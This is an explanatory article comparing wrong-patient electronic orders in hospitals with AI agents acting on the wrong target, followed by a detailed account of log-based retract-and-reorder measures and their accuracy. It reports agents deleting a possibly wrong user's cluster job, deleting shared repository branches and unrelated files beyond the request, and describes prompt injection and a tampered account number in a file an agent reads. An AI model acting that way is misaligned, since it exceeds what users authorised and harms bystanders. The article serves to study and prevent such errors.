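# Detecting AI agent actions aimed at the wrong target: evidence from wrong-patient medical orders

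## What wrong-patient orders and misdirected agent actions have in common

A wrong-patient order is an electronic order for a drug, test or procedure that a clinician places in one patient's record but intends for another. Hospitals have counted these errors and tried to prevent them since at least the early 2010s. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, can make the same kind of error. An agent may send, cancel, delete or update something as asked, but do it to the wrong person, file, account or machine. A misdirected action is an action of the right kind, validly formed and permitted, that is taken on a target other than the intended one.

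Stanford Health Care's *Fibrinolytic Given in Error Due to Multitasking and Distraction* describes a resident (a doctor in specialist training) who was advising on two patients and had both charts open. One patient needed an intravenous fibrinolytic, a drug that dissolves blood clots, but the resident lost concentration and entered the order in the other patient's chart. The ward pharmacist verified it. When a nurse asked whether the infusion could run on that ward, the pharmacist asked a resident on the patient's main team why the drug was needed, and got a logical but inconclusive answer. The pharmacist then read the consulting resident's notes, found what seemed to be enough reason for the drug, and heard from a colleague that the low dose was common. The infusion went ahead. No one discovered the mistake for thirteen hours, but the patient was not harmed.

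Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the agent case, which is adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the cluster, a group of computers that runs jobs for many people, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic designed a safeguard to block this kind of action because the user may have meant a different job, and the chosen one may have belonged to someone else.

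There is little wrong with either action except its target. The fibrinolytic was the right drug at an ordinary dose, and deleting a job is a normal way to cancel it. Both errors can also do harm in two ways. According to PSNet, a patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a mix-up exposes one patient to a drug chosen for someone else, to which they may be allergic, and probably leaves the other patient untreated. On the cluster, the agent would delete a stranger's job and leave the user's own job running.

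### Targets, binding and the four outcomes

An electronic health record is a hospital's or practice's computer record of a patient's history, results and treatment. An order is an instruction that a clinician enters in that record, such as to give a drug or run a test. The agent's counterpart to an order is a tool call, a structured request for outside software to do something. It consists of the tool's name and a set of arguments.

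The target is the person, record, file, account or system that the action changes. People rarely refer to a target by its identifier. They say "Alex", "the launch doc" or "my job", and someone or something has to turn that phrase into one address, file or job number, a step called target binding. A clinician binds the target by opening a chart, often well before writing the order, while an agent does so when it fills in an argument.

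Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, divide an action into three parts: the tool, the targets the agent has matched to the request, and the remaining arguments, such as the text of a message. This lets them judge the tool and the target separately. For example, an agent asked to move the launch meeting to Thursday might choose the right tool but the wrong meeting.

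| Tool | Target | Outcome | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Successful action | Moves the launch meeting |
| Right | Wrong | Misdirected action | Moves some other meeting |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong tool | Deletes the launch meeting |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong tool and wrong target | Deletes some other meeting |

The misdirected action satisfies two conditions at once:

tool = intended tool, and target ≠ intended target

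Suresh Babu and Indukuri call this an entity binding failure. No model in their experiment chose the wrong tool, so every wrong action met these two conditions. When a request has several targets, as in "send Alex the latest launch document", one wrong binding is enough to cause this failure.

Hospital researchers classify order errors in much the same way. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) distinguish wrong-patient errors from wrong-order errors (a different drug or test than the one intended) and wrong-parameter errors, such as a wrong dose or frequency. The table above has no row for a wrong dose, because a dose is neither a tool nor a target.

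The formula assumes an intended target that someone could identify, but the request does not always make the target clear. If a user says "delete the old launch plan" and several old launch plans exist, the user may well have one in mind, but neither the request nor the files show which. Suresh Babu and Indukuri count any deletion in that situation as unsafe. This is stricter than the formula, under which a lucky guess would pass.

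### Why the ordinary checks pass

An agent told to "email Alex about the launch" might find both Alex Chen and Alex Kumar in the address book and pick Kumar when the user meant Chen.

The call first goes through a format check. An email tool typically requires a recipient with an "@" and a domain, so the bare word "Alex" would fail, but both men's addresses would pass. An example in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that write themselves rules after failures, shows how little this check protects against choosing the wrong recipient. An agent tried to email "Sergei Kuznetsov" and "Viktor Kuznetsov" by name, and the tool returned an "Invalid email address" error. The error stopped the call before either name had been matched to a contact. The agent then wrote a rule to look up addresses first. If several contacts match, it is to pick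 the best one by exact name, same city or most recent contact, and ask the user if the choice is still ambiguous. When the agent follows this rule, the address will pass the format check whichever Kuznetsov it picks.

The next check, on permissions, compares the caller's rights with the action and the thing acted on. The user may write to either Alex, just as the resident could order drugs for either patient, so this check would catch neither mistake. A cluster that enforces ownership would block the agent from deleting another user's job, but not from deleting the wrong one of the user's own jobs. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, built a simulated company in which each of 11 agents has its own identity token and the servers reject calls without a valid one. Such a rule keeps a personnel agent out of the code repository but doesn't stop it from acting on the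 wrong personnel case.

Then the tool runs and returns a success message, which is true because the mail server did deliver the email it received. The sent folder and the server's log agree, and an agent that reads them back to verify its work will find exactly what it expected. Yu and colleagues warn that local errors in parameters can spread silently through a long workflow. They can catch such errors in their benchmark because each task comes with a reference answer that specifies the expected final state or the key parameters, but in ordinary use nobody has written such an answer.

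The people who checked the fibrinolytic order were in a similar position. They compared the order with the drug's usual dose, the notes and the ward's practice, and found each comparison acceptable. Nobody asked the resident who wrote the order which patient it was for. One lesson Sang Hoon Woo, a Stanford hospital physician, drew from the case was that pharmacists should contact the person who wrote the order.

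### Evidence of intent has to come from outside the action

Wrong-patient orders and misdirected agent actions share a difficulty that the psychologist Donald Norman described in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981). He argued that a monitor with access only to the specification of an act can judge "how well the act is performed, not if it is the correct one". In his example, a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror said "window" instead. The confused passenger asked what to do, and the driver kept repeating the request with the same wrong word through several rounds. Whatever monitored the driver's speech presumably checked only that "window" was said properly, so it didn't detect the error.

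The same holds for the two Alexes. Two users with identical address books could give an agent identical instructions, one meaning Alex Chen and the other Alex Kumar. Any call that is right for one user would be wrong for the other, so inspecting the call, the address book and the server's reply cannot show whether the action was misdirected. Evidence of which Alex the user meant has to come from somewhere else.

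*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit on what agents can do before they ask. Suppose one world contains a single flight reservation under the name Sophia Silva, another contains two, and every search open to the agent returns results with the same distribution in both. Because the agent can respond only to what it has read, it must be equally likely in both worlds to cancel a flight before first asking the user a question. If the worlds look similar but not identical to the agent, the two probabilities can differ by at most the total-variation distance between the transcripts, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Adding a line to the prompt that urges caution does not remove this limit, because it changes the agent's rate of acting by the same amount in both worlds, within a similar margin, including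 the one where acting was fine.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that an agent should run a read-only search when that can settle the matter and ask the user when it can't. But if a search lists both reservations, the agent learns that there is a choice to make and still doesn't know which flight the user wants to cancel.

A person's later correction can also provide evidence of what they intended. *New Patient Mistakenly Checked in as Another* (Green and Adelman, 2016) describes a 55-year-old man whose doctor already had a patient of the same name and age. A new receptionist checked him in under the other man's record. The doctor examined him and ordered a cholesterol test that he did need, so nothing seemed wrong to her. The results and her dietary advice went to the other patient, who had given no blood and was already taking a cholesterol drug. The staff noticed the mistake only when he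 phoned the office. Clinicians also correct themselves, and hospitals can count these corrections by searching their logs for orders that a clinician cancels and promptly places again for a different patient. Corrections are strong evidence, but they come after the action and only if somebody notices the error. Zhao and colleagues would let an agent act on an unsettled claim if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone, so that the user can correct it early.

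A mismatch between an action and its target is another source of evidence, and it can be available before the action runs. PSNet (2015) summarises a study of an alert meant to prevent wrong-patient medication orders by requiring clinicians to enter an appropriate diagnosis. Elsewhere, PSNet mentions software that compares a drug's usual purpose with the patient's list of known problems. Agents can encounter similar mismatches. In one of the test requests that Zhao and colleagues wrote, the user says "delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty", but the folder's record shows one item. Either the user is mistaken or they mean a different folder. This kind of evidence is indirect because it assumes that a doctor rarely wants a drug for someone without the matching illness. It doesn't help when the wrong target suits the action about as well as the right one, as with the cholesterol test, which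 was a plausible order for both 55-year-olds.

The remaining possibility is for a person or program that did not make the original choice to reread the user's request and compare it with the agent's tool call. Anthropic's checker uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results those calls returned. The company acknowledges that if the user never named "job abc123", the checker cannot tell whether the agent found that identifier in a query or made it up. A record of where the agent got the identifier would answer that question, but an identifier from a genuine search may still belong to the wrong job. When the request is as vague as "cancel my job", a second reader can establish at most that it is ambiguous, and then somebody has to ask the user.

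### Slips and planning errors

Norman defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In a planning error, the person does what they intended, but the intention was wrong. Spector and colleagues use this division to sort the reasons clinicians give for order errors. Execution errors, in which someone carries out a correct plan incorrectly, include slips such as clicking on the wrong drug and lapses such as forgetting to hold a drug after an abnormal test result. Planning errors come from gaps in knowledge or misapplied rules. Sources differ in the terms they use. According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, the psychologist James Reason used "mistake" only for a wrong plan, while an influential report by the US Institute of Medicine used "error" for both kinds.

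Acting on the wrong object is a familiar kind of slip. Norman's collection includes a person who put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup and another who bit into a companion's piece of bread. He calls these description errors and traces them to an intention specified too loosely to single out one object. UXmatters (2020) defines them as "the right action on the wrong object". The fibrinolytic order fits this definition because the resident had the right drug and the right patient in mind but typed the order in the wrong chart. If the resident had wrongly believed that a patient needed the drug and ordered it in that patient's chart, that would have been a planning error, and checking the patient's identity would not have helped.

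Some wrong-patient orders result from a false belief rather than a slip. The receptionist did what she meant to do, but she was wrong about who was standing at the desk. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, cite a provider who mistook a newborn's record, labelled as the male child of Jane Doe, for the mother's and ordered psychotropic drugs for the baby.

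The error by the agent on the cluster looks more like the receptionist's than the resident's. From the user's side it was an execution error, because the plan was sound and the agent carried it out wrongly. But the agent acted on the job it intended to, having chosen that job by a poor rule, which was to pick the closest name. This difference probably matters for prevention. A clinician who has slipped still knows which patient the order is for, so seeing the name on the screen may be enough to reveal the mistake. An agent that has misread "my job" doesn't know which job is the right one, and may simply confirm its choice when shown it again.

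### Neighbouring failures

An agent that deletes a meeting it should have moved has chosen the wrong tool, an error that is usually easy to distinguish from choosing the wrong target. One of Norman's cases is harder to classify. A photographer meant to press the button that turns off the exposure meter but pressed the shutter button and took a picture. Norman lists this among the description errors because the photographer was right to press a button but pressed the wrong one. But if the target is the thing an action changes, this was a wrong tool, because the button was only the means of performing an operation on the camera. The same ambiguity arises for agents when a company has one ticket system for personnel and another for IT. Filing a ticket in the wrong system counts as a wrong tool if each system has its own tool, and as a wrong target if a single tool takes the system's name as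 an argument.

Exceeding the scope of a request means doing more than the user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the examples of an agent that deletes unrelated files or rewrites configuration the user never mentioned. The paper treats this as a problem of authorisation, distinct from a lack of ability. Another case from Anthropic's log is on the border between excess and misdirection. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic files this under scope escalation. If the user did mean only the local copies, and the agent left those alone, it acted on none of the intended branches, which is better described as misdirection.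 Deleting both the local and the shared copies would have been excess. Anthropic also has a separate class for honest mistakes, such as an agent wrongly believing that a branch is its own, and these are closer to misdirection than overeager behaviour is.

In a hijack, usually called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. A payment example in *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on limiting agents by tracking where their arguments come from, helps show where hijacks end and misdirected actions begin. The user tells the agent to read a file and pay the electricity bill it describes, and the agent takes the account number from the file. *Agent-Sentry* classifies this as legitimate because the file contains no commands, the payment matches the bill and the user asked for a payment based on the file. If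 a fraudster had changed only the account number, all three conditions would still hold, but the money would go to the wrong account. As in other misdirected actions, the agent would have used the right tool and valid arguments to make a permitted payment, but here it would have correctly copied a target supplied by an attacker.

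## Counting wrong-patient orders from computer logs

Before hospitals began searching their computer logs, they knew about wrong-patient orders mostly from voluntary staff reports, which made the error look rare. In 2003 the United States Pharmacopeia, which ran a database of reported medication errors, found a mean of nine wrong-patient orders per institution across 120 institutions with computerised ordering. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's interview *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?*, the physician Jason Adelman compares nine reports per hospital in a year with more than 5,000 errors found at one large medical centre using a log search he developed.

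The two numbers are less comparable than they look. The National Quality Forum (NQF), a US body that endorses measures of health-care quality, reviewed Adelman's method in 2020. NQF's *Measure Worksheet*, which includes the developers' own submission, says the nine reports came from a period of seven months, or about 15 a year. The 5,000 errors came from four hospitals, or about 1,300 each, and include tests and scans as well as drugs. Adjusting for the time period and the number of hospitals lowers the ratio from nearly 600 to 1 to about 85 to 1 per hospital. The remaining gap is still very large, though some of it may reflect the size of the hospitals. Other research has also found that staff voluntarily report few adverse events. NQF's file cites a 2011 study in which staff had reported 4 of 393 adverse events, and a federal review in which they had reported 8 of 120.

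Counts this low also made prevention hard to study. If a hospital gets 15 reports a year and a safeguard halves the number of errors, a drop to seven or eight reports could easily be due to chance. A campaign that encouraged staff to report more could raise the count while errors were falling.

### The retract-and-reorder query

In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) counted the corrections that clinicians make to their own orders. They counted retract-and-reorder events, in which a clinician cancels an order within 10 minutes of placing it and then places it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

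To find these events, a hospital needs only a few fields for each order: the patient, the clinician who entered it, what was ordered, when it was placed, and when and by whom it was cancelled. The search then runs as follows:

1. Take every order in the period, leaving out batch orders (such as a flu vaccine for a whole risk group) and orders that the computer generates itself.
2. Keep the orders that the same clinician cancelled within 10 minutes of placing them.
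3. Drop any order that someone had already acted on before the cancellation.
4. For each order that is left, look for the clinician's next uncancelled order of the same kind for a different patient, placed within 10 minutes of the cancellation.
5. If there is one, count one event.

Writing t₁ for the time of the first order, c for the cancellation and t₂ for the second order, the conditions are:

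c − t₁ ≤ 10 minutes, and t₂ − c ≤ 10 minutes

same clinician, same kind of order, different patient

The rate is the number of events divided by all orders in the period, times 100,000.

Most of these rules come from NQF, but Spector and colleagues add the rule that excludes batch and computer-generated orders. The two orders do not have to match exactly, because the computer may adjust a dose to the second patient's weight. The "clinician" is whoever typed the order, since that person could have picked the wrong chart. If a nurse enters a doctor's spoken instruction, the nurse counts as the clinician.

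An earlier version of the query also excluded events in which anyone reordered the same thing for the first patient within 24 hours, presumably because the reorder suggested that the first patient had needed it after all. The developers dropped this rule after finding that it removed 20% to 25% of events without making the remaining ones appreciably more accurate.

The invented log below shows what the query catches. Each row is one sequence of actions, and the last column gives what actually happened, which is not in the data the query uses.

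| First order | Cancellation | Next order | Flagged? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, Dr Ames, chest X-ray, patient 1 | 09:02, Dr Ames | 09:03, Dr Ames, chest X-ray, patient 2 | Yes | Wrong patient |
| 09:20, Dr Ames, heparin, patient 3 | 09:22, Dr Ames | 09:23, Dr Ames, heparin at a lower dose, patient 3 | No, same patient | Wrong dose |
| 10:00, Dr Boyd, potassium, patient 4 | 10:04, pharmacist | 10:06, Dr Boyd, potassium, patient 5 | No, someone else cancelled | Wrong patient |
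| 10:30, Dr Boyd, CT scan, patient 6 | 10:44, Dr Boyd | 10:45, Dr Boyd, CT scan, patient 7 | No, 14 minutes to cancel | Wrong patient |
| 11:00, Dr Ames, insulin, patient 8 | None | None | No | Wrong patient |
| 11:30, Dr Boyd, repeat blood count, patient 9 | 11:31, Dr Boyd | 11:33, Dr Boyd, blood count, patient 10 | Yes | Accidental duplicate |

The query flags the X-ray and the blood count. Only the X-ray was a wrong-patient order, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged events that are real errors, is 50%. The query found one of the four wrong-patient orders in the log (the X-ray, but not the potassium, the CT scan or the insulin), so its recall, the share of real errors that it flags, is 25%.

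### Checking the flagged events by telephone

A hospital can estimate the positive predictive value by asking the clinicians. From May to August 2010, Adelman and colleagues did this at Montefiore Medical Center in New York. They ran the query every 12 hours and telephoned some of the clinicians it flagged within 12 hours of the event. These interviews confirmed 170 of 223 events as wrong-patient orders. They then applied the confirmed share to a full year of orders, from 2009:

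170 ÷ 223 = 76.2%

6,885 flagged events × 0.762 = 5,246 wrong-patient orders

5,246 ÷ 9,024,723 orders × 100,000 = 58 per 100,000 orders

The 95% confidence interval for the confirmed share is 70.6% to 81.9%, which would put the year's total between about 4,860 and 5,640. This range accounts only for sampling error. The multiplication removes false alarms from the count but adds nothing for errors that the query missed, so 5,246 is an estimate of only the errors that clinicians quickly corrected, although people often quote it as an estimate of all wrong-patient orders at Montefiore.

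Two other health systems repeated the interviews. A Veterans Affairs system in New York confirmed 81 of 100 flagged events in 2015, and NewYork-Presbyterian confirmed 188 of 245 in 2019. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023), a review of 15 papers, cites another study with a lower figure of 66.7%, but with a wide interval of 54.7% to 78.5%. So roughly one flagged event in four is a false alarm. Some false alarms occur when a clinician cancels a duplicate and then happens to order the same thing for the next patient, as with the blood count in the invented log. Others come from specialist rounds, such as those for intravenous feeding, where clinicians rapidly discontinue orders for reasons unrelated to a mix-up.

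Published rates are comparable only if they treat these false alarms the same way. Montefiore's rate of 58 per 100,000 excludes them, and the rate with them included was 76. NQF's file gives a range of 58 to 163 across health systems, but the 163, from emergency departments at NewYork-Presbyterian, includes false alarms. If about 77% of those events were real, the comparable rate would be about 125.

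The NQF staff rated the measure's validity as moderate and its reliability as high. The evidence for reliability is weaker than that rating suggests. In one test, the developers ran the query three times on the same 12,262,023 orders and found 7,128 events each time. Any fixed query will return the same count on unchanged data, even if every event is a false alarm. A second test showed that rates differed among six hospitals by far more than chance would explain. This test is more informative, but it doesn't show whether clinicians at the hospitals with high rates make more errors or catch more of the errors they make.

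### Building and tuning a measure

Spector and colleagues describe how to build this kind of measure for any type of order error. Every 30 minutes, a program copies new orders and cancellations into a separate database and searches it for events. For each event, it enters the details of both orders in a survey form and emails a link to the researchers, who phone the clinician within six hours. They don't call anyone who has given or declined an interview in the past three months.

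The interviewer asks open-ended questions about what happened, why, and what could have prevented it, but does not ask whether the clinician made a mistake. Two clinicians then independently classify the event from the answers and the order details, and a third settles disagreements. A reviewer who is unsure must code the event as a false alarm, which lowers the estimated positive predictive value.

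Spector and colleagues calculate the confidence interval with the exact binomial method, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower limit is the true share at which a result at least as high as the one observed would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is set the same way for results at least as low. *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations* (Adelman, 2022), the final report on a federal grant, reports this interval as 70.9% to 81.9% for the 188 confirmed events out of 245 at NewYork-Presbyterian. The usual approximation gives 71.4% to 82.0%, so the choice of method makes little difference at this sample size.

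How the researchers chose whom to call probably matters more. Adelman notes that the interviews took place on weekdays during business hours and that the clinicians were not a random sample. Some may also have been unwilling to admit an error, which would make the query look less accurate than it is. Nobody knows whether including nights and weekends would raise or lower the measured accuracy.

The interviews also show where the query needs changing. When Spector and colleagues tested a measure of wrong doses, they found clinicians replacing one 40 mg order with two 20 mg orders. The total dose was the same, so they rewrote the query to ignore this pattern. They also consider the size of a change, because a switch from 29 to 30 units of insulin may only reflect what the pharmacy stocks, whereas a switch from 3 to 30 is likely to correct an error.

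Then there are the time windows. Spector and colleagues illustrate the choice with a measure of wrong-frequency orders, in which a clinician cancels a drug order and places it again for the same patient with a different schedule. They interviewed clinicians about 151 events, counted all events among 6,185,099 orders, and calculated how large a trial would have to be under each pair of windows. These are five of their 30 combinations:

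| Minutes to cancel | Minutes to reorder | Confirmed / interviewed | Positive predictive value | Events in all orders | Sample a trial needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 72 / 80 | 90% | 5,643 | 129,720 |
| 5 | 10 | 78 / 89 | 88% | 6,184 | 125,896 |
| 10 | 10 | 98 / 116 | 84% | 8,560 | 98,958 |
| 30 | 2 | 117 / 135 | 87% | 11,982 | 66,630 |
| 30 | 10 | 130 / 151 | 86% | 13,186 | 61,472 |

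The longest windows produce slightly more false alarms than the shortest, but they cut the required sample by more than half. A rough formula explains why. Let f be the rate of flagged events and v the positive predictive value. Suppose a safeguard reduces real errors and leaves false alarms alone. In a trial with n orders, the drop in flagged events is proportional to n × f × v, while the random variation in the count grows only with the square root of n × f. Keeping the ratio of the two constant gives:

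n is proportional to 1 ÷ (f × v²)

Going from the shortest windows to the longest multiplies f by 2.34 and v² by about 0.91. The formula therefore predicts that the required sample will shrink by a factor of 2.14, and in the table it shrinks by 2.11. Because v is squared, a loss of accuracy increases the sample more than an equal proportional loss of events. Longer windows don't always reduce the sample. With five minutes to cancel, stretching the reorder window from four minutes to eight raises the sample from 123,600 to 126,572, because it adds only 157 events and lowers the positive predictive value from 90% to 88%.

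The sample sizes in the table also assume that every order is independent. In a real trial, the same clinician places many orders, often several in a row for one patient, and a clinician in the wrong chart may place all of them for the wrong patient. The trial would then need more orders than the table shows.

For wrong-patient orders, the balance instead slightly favors shorter windows. At NewYork-Presbyterian in 2017, 73% of the events found with two 30-minute windows also fell within two 10-minute windows. Interviews about events outside the 10-minute windows confirmed only 24 of 84 as errors, or 29%. So out of 100 events found with the long windows, about 73 would be early ones, containing 56 real errors, and 27 would be later ones, containing about 8. The 10-minute windows would find 56 of the 64 errors, or 88%, with about 17 false alarms instead of 36. By the formula above, a trial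 using the long windows would need a sample about 6% larger than one using the short windows. These estimates are approximate, partly because NQF and Adelman describe the reorder window for those 84 interviews differently.

The two measures probably differ because one pattern arises by chance more often than the other. A doctor has little reason to cancel a drug and reorder it for the same patient on a new schedule unless something was wrong with the first order or had changed since. But doctors routinely order the same blood test for two patients within half an hour, and a longer window will include more cases where the second order follows an unrelated cancellation.

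### Other ways to find errors in the record

Hospitals have tried at least three other kinds of search. The shares in the table come from different hospitals and, more importantly, are based on different definitions of an error.

| Method | What it flags | Share confirmed | Confirmed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retract-and-reorder | An order cancelled and then placed for another patient | 76% | Wrong-patient order |
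| Rapid discontinuation | A drug order stopped within 45 minutes | 66% | Inappropriate order of any kind |
| Voiding | A drug order that someone marks as void | 70% to 93% | Ordering error of any kind |
| Voiding, with "wrong patient" as the reason | A drug order voided for that reason | 48% | Void for which that reason was accurate |
| Contradiction trigger | An imaging order with a missing or conflicting side | 88% | Wrong or missing side |

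Searching for rapidly discontinued orders is the simplest method and came first. In 2008 Ross Koppel and colleagues looked at drug orders that clinicians stopped soon after placing them. According to Garrod and colleagues, 66% of those stopped within 45 minutes were inappropriate, compared with 55% of those stopped within two hours. Adelman later ran a similar search on all types of order, with a 30-minute limit, and confirmed 260 of 344 as errors. This method doesn't depend on a second order, so it can catch mistakes that nobody follows with a corrected order, but it doesn't show what the mistake was.

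Few quick cancellations seem to involve the wrong patient. In 2018, clinicians in the health system that Spector and colleagues studied placed 21,401,986 orders and cancelled 385,965 of them within 30 minutes. Wrong-patient events make up 3.6% of these cancellations according to the paper's text, but 3.0% according to its table. The lower figure is right, because the table counts 11,537 wrong-patient events (5,764 drug orders and 5,773 others), which is 2.99% of the cancellations. Adelman's grant report also gives 3.6%, but as a share of all retract-and-reorder events. That fits the counts even less well, because wrong-patient events make up 9.3% of the total when combined with the 112,114 orders that clinicians changed and placed again for the same patient.

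Some record systems let a clinician mark an order as void, meaning that it was placed in error, and ask for a reason. These reasons are often inaccurate. In one study that Garrod and colleagues review, "wrong patient" was accurate for only 48% (±10 percentage points) of the voided orders with that reason. In two later studies, reasons of all kinds were accurate 70% and 80% of the time. Garrod and colleagues also point out that voiding is a form of voluntary reporting, since a clinician who doesn't want to admit an error can discontinue the order instead.

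Voided orders include some errors that the retract-and-reorder query cannot detect. In one study, pharmacists had voided nearly half of the orders that proved to be errors, and the query's same-clinician rule would exclude all of those. In another, the median time from order to void was about 23 minutes, so more than half of the voids came after the query's 10-minute window. Both figures cover every kind of medication error. The query may miss a smaller share of wrong-patient orders, because in Adelman's report other people catch wrong-dose and wrong-frequency errors more often than wrong-patient ones.

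A contradiction trigger flags orders that contain conflicting information, whether or not anyone corrected them. *Detection and Remediation of Misidentification Errors in Radiology Examination Ordering* (Sheehan, Safdar and colleagues, 2020) describes one for imaging orders at a veterans' hospital in Wisconsin. Each order had a field for the side of the body, with the values left, right or none, and a free-text history such as "left knee pain". The trigger flagged orders in which the two disagreed, as well as orders for one-sided examinations that gave no side anywhere. It excluded orders clearly meant for both sides.

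The trigger flagged 440 of 76,468 orders in a year, and reviewers confirmed 389 as errors. Of these, 301 didn't specify a side, and the other 88 contained a contradiction. Sheehan and colleagues compared the confirmed errors with those found by a checklist that radiology staff completed before imaging, which had identified 154 wrong-side orders over the same year. Both methods found 47 of the same errors, or 31% of those identified by the checklist and 12% of those identified by the trigger.

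These percentages are rare estimates of recall, although each method is measured only against another incomplete one. Sheehan and colleagues say they could not calculate the trigger's true sensitivity (recall) because they would have had to review a huge number of unflagged orders by hand. The trigger missed so many errors because, in 89 of the 154 checklist errors, the side field and the history agreed but were both wrong, so no comparison within the order could have revealed the mistake. Staff sometimes discovered these errors by asking the patient.

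A wrong-patient order is often consistent in the same way. If a doctor opens the wrong chart and orders an X-ray for "left knee pain", the side on the order will still match the history. To catch the error, a trigger would have to compare the order with the rest of the patient's record, and even that would have missed the cholesterol test that suited both 55-year-olds.

### Errors the query misses

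The retract-and-reorder query can find a wrong-patient order only if the person who entered it cancels it within 10 minutes, before anyone acts on it, and soon places the same order for another patient. The query therefore misses the error if the clinician doesn't notice it in time, as in the fibrinolytic case at Stanford, where the mistake went undiscovered for thirteen hours. It also misses the error if a pharmacist cancels the order, if a nurse has already drawn the blood, or if the clinician cancels the order but leaves a colleague to place the correct one.

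The recall of the query is:

recall = flagged real errors ÷ (flagged real errors + missed errors)

At Montefiore in 2009, the query flagged about 5,246 real errors. If it missed another 5,246, its recall was 50%, and if it missed 50,000, its recall was below 10%. The interviews can't narrow this down because they started with events the query had already flagged. Comparing time windows doesn't settle it either, because the 88% calculated above is a share of the errors that longer windows would find, and those windows also require the same clinician to cancel and reorder.

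Adelman's query excluded any order that someone other than the ordering clinician cancelled, so it can't show what share of all wrong-patient errors clinicians catch themselves. Among the confirmed errors it found, the clinician who made the error caught it in 93% of cases, and another person prompted the clinician to cancel in the other 7%. How often pharmacists and nurses catch wrong-patient orders overall remains unknown.

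Reliance on corrections also complicates the use of the measure in trials. The rate of flagged errors is a product:

flagged errors = errors made × share quickly corrected

Suppose clinicians place 100 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 and quickly correct 60 of them. A new screen layout then makes the patient's name harder to see after signing, so they correct only 50. The measure would show a 17% improvement, even though clinicians make as many errors as before and more of them reach patients. A layout that helped clinicians notice their errors would raise the count and look harmful. In a trial, a fall in events therefore indicates a fall in errors only if the safeguard leaves the share of quick corrections about the same. Any count of AI agents' misdirected actions that relied on users' corrections would need the same assumption.

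Several members of the NQF committee raised related doubts. One found the measure's link to poor outcomes unclear, since it counts only errors that someone caught. Another wanted the developers to turn it into an outcome measure that follows what happens to both patients when nobody catches the mistake. A third doubted that comparisons between hospitals were meaningful, because each installation of a record system may have its own weaknesses.

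### Whether near misses share the causes of harmful errors

The developers answer these doubts by arguing that near misses, errors caught before they do harm, have the same causes as the errors that hurt people. If so, a safeguard that prevents near misses should also prevent harmful errors. Spector and colleagues add that near misses are up to 100 times as common, which gives a trial enough events to analyze.

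To support the claim that accidents and near misses share causes, NQF's file cites a theoretical model by the safety researcher T. W. van der Schaaf. In the model, both begin with the same failures, and the outcome differs only when a person steps in and recovers the situation. The model makes the claim clear but is not evidence for it. The file also cites two studies led by David Bates. The first, from 1995, reviewed 4,031 patient records and found similar underlying causes for 247 adverse drug events and 194 near misses. The second, from 1998, found that computerised ordering reduced both serious medication errors and near misses.

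Neither study was specifically about wrong-patient orders, and the results may not apply to them. According to the same NQF file, computerised ordering may have made wrong-patient orders more frequent even as it reduced medication errors overall, so a result for all medication errors could hide an opposite one for this type. The 1995 counts also don't fit the ratio of 100 to 1, since the reviewers found fewer near misses than adverse events. This is weak evidence against the ratio, however, because an adverse drug event need not involve an error, and chart review may miss mistakes that a doctor fixed within a minute or two.

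A more specific reason for caution is that 97% of the wrong-patient errors confirmed in Adelman's interviews were execution errors, such as clicking on the wrong name. Wrong-dose, wrong-frequency and wrong-route errors were mostly planning errors (62% to 69%), and pharmacists and other clinicians caught a substantial proportion of them. This makes sense because people recognise their own slips on the screen more easily than their own mistaken beliefs.

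If the same is true within wrong-patient orders, a query that depends on self-correction will find mostly slips. It would tend to miss errors like those of the provider who mistook a newborn's record for the mother's, or the receptionist who checked a man in under another patient's name. The 97% may therefore reflect which errors clinicians correct quickly as much as which errors they make.

Slips also reach patients. The fibrinolytic order began with the kind of distraction that clinicians describe when they explain their near misses, so the developers' argument is plausible for errors like it. Garrod and colleagues call near misses a good proxy for errors that reach patients but warn against treating the two as the same. A direct test would compare the causes of corrected wrong-patient orders with the causes of those that nobody caught in time. Until then, a fall in retract-and-reorder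 events is good evidence that a safeguard prevents slips, but much weaker evidence that it would have prevented the receptionist's error.

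## How often wrong-patient orders happen, and why

In 2009, clinicians at Montefiore Medical Center placed about one in every 1,700 orders for the wrong patient and quickly corrected it. Rates in later studies range from about 8 to 186 per 100,000, partly because the studies counted different things. In the table below, the Montefiore figure comes from Adelman and colleagues, the 2018 figure from Spector and colleagues, and the figure for five New York emergency departments from NQF. *Risk factors for wrong-patient medication orders in the emergency department* (Krummrey, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) provides the Swiss figure. The last three rows come from a New York trial of limiting how many patient records a clinician can open at once, and give a rate for each of its two groups.

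| Setting | What the rate counts | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Montefiore, all settings, 2009 | 5,246 errors in 9,024,723 orders, false alarms removed | 58 |
| Large health system, all settings, 2018 | 11,537 events in 21,401,986 orders | 54 |
| Five New York emergency departments, 2010–2013 | 5,637 events in 3,457,342 orders | 163 |
| Swiss emergency department, 2017–2021 | 1,031 events in 561,099 drug orders | 184 |
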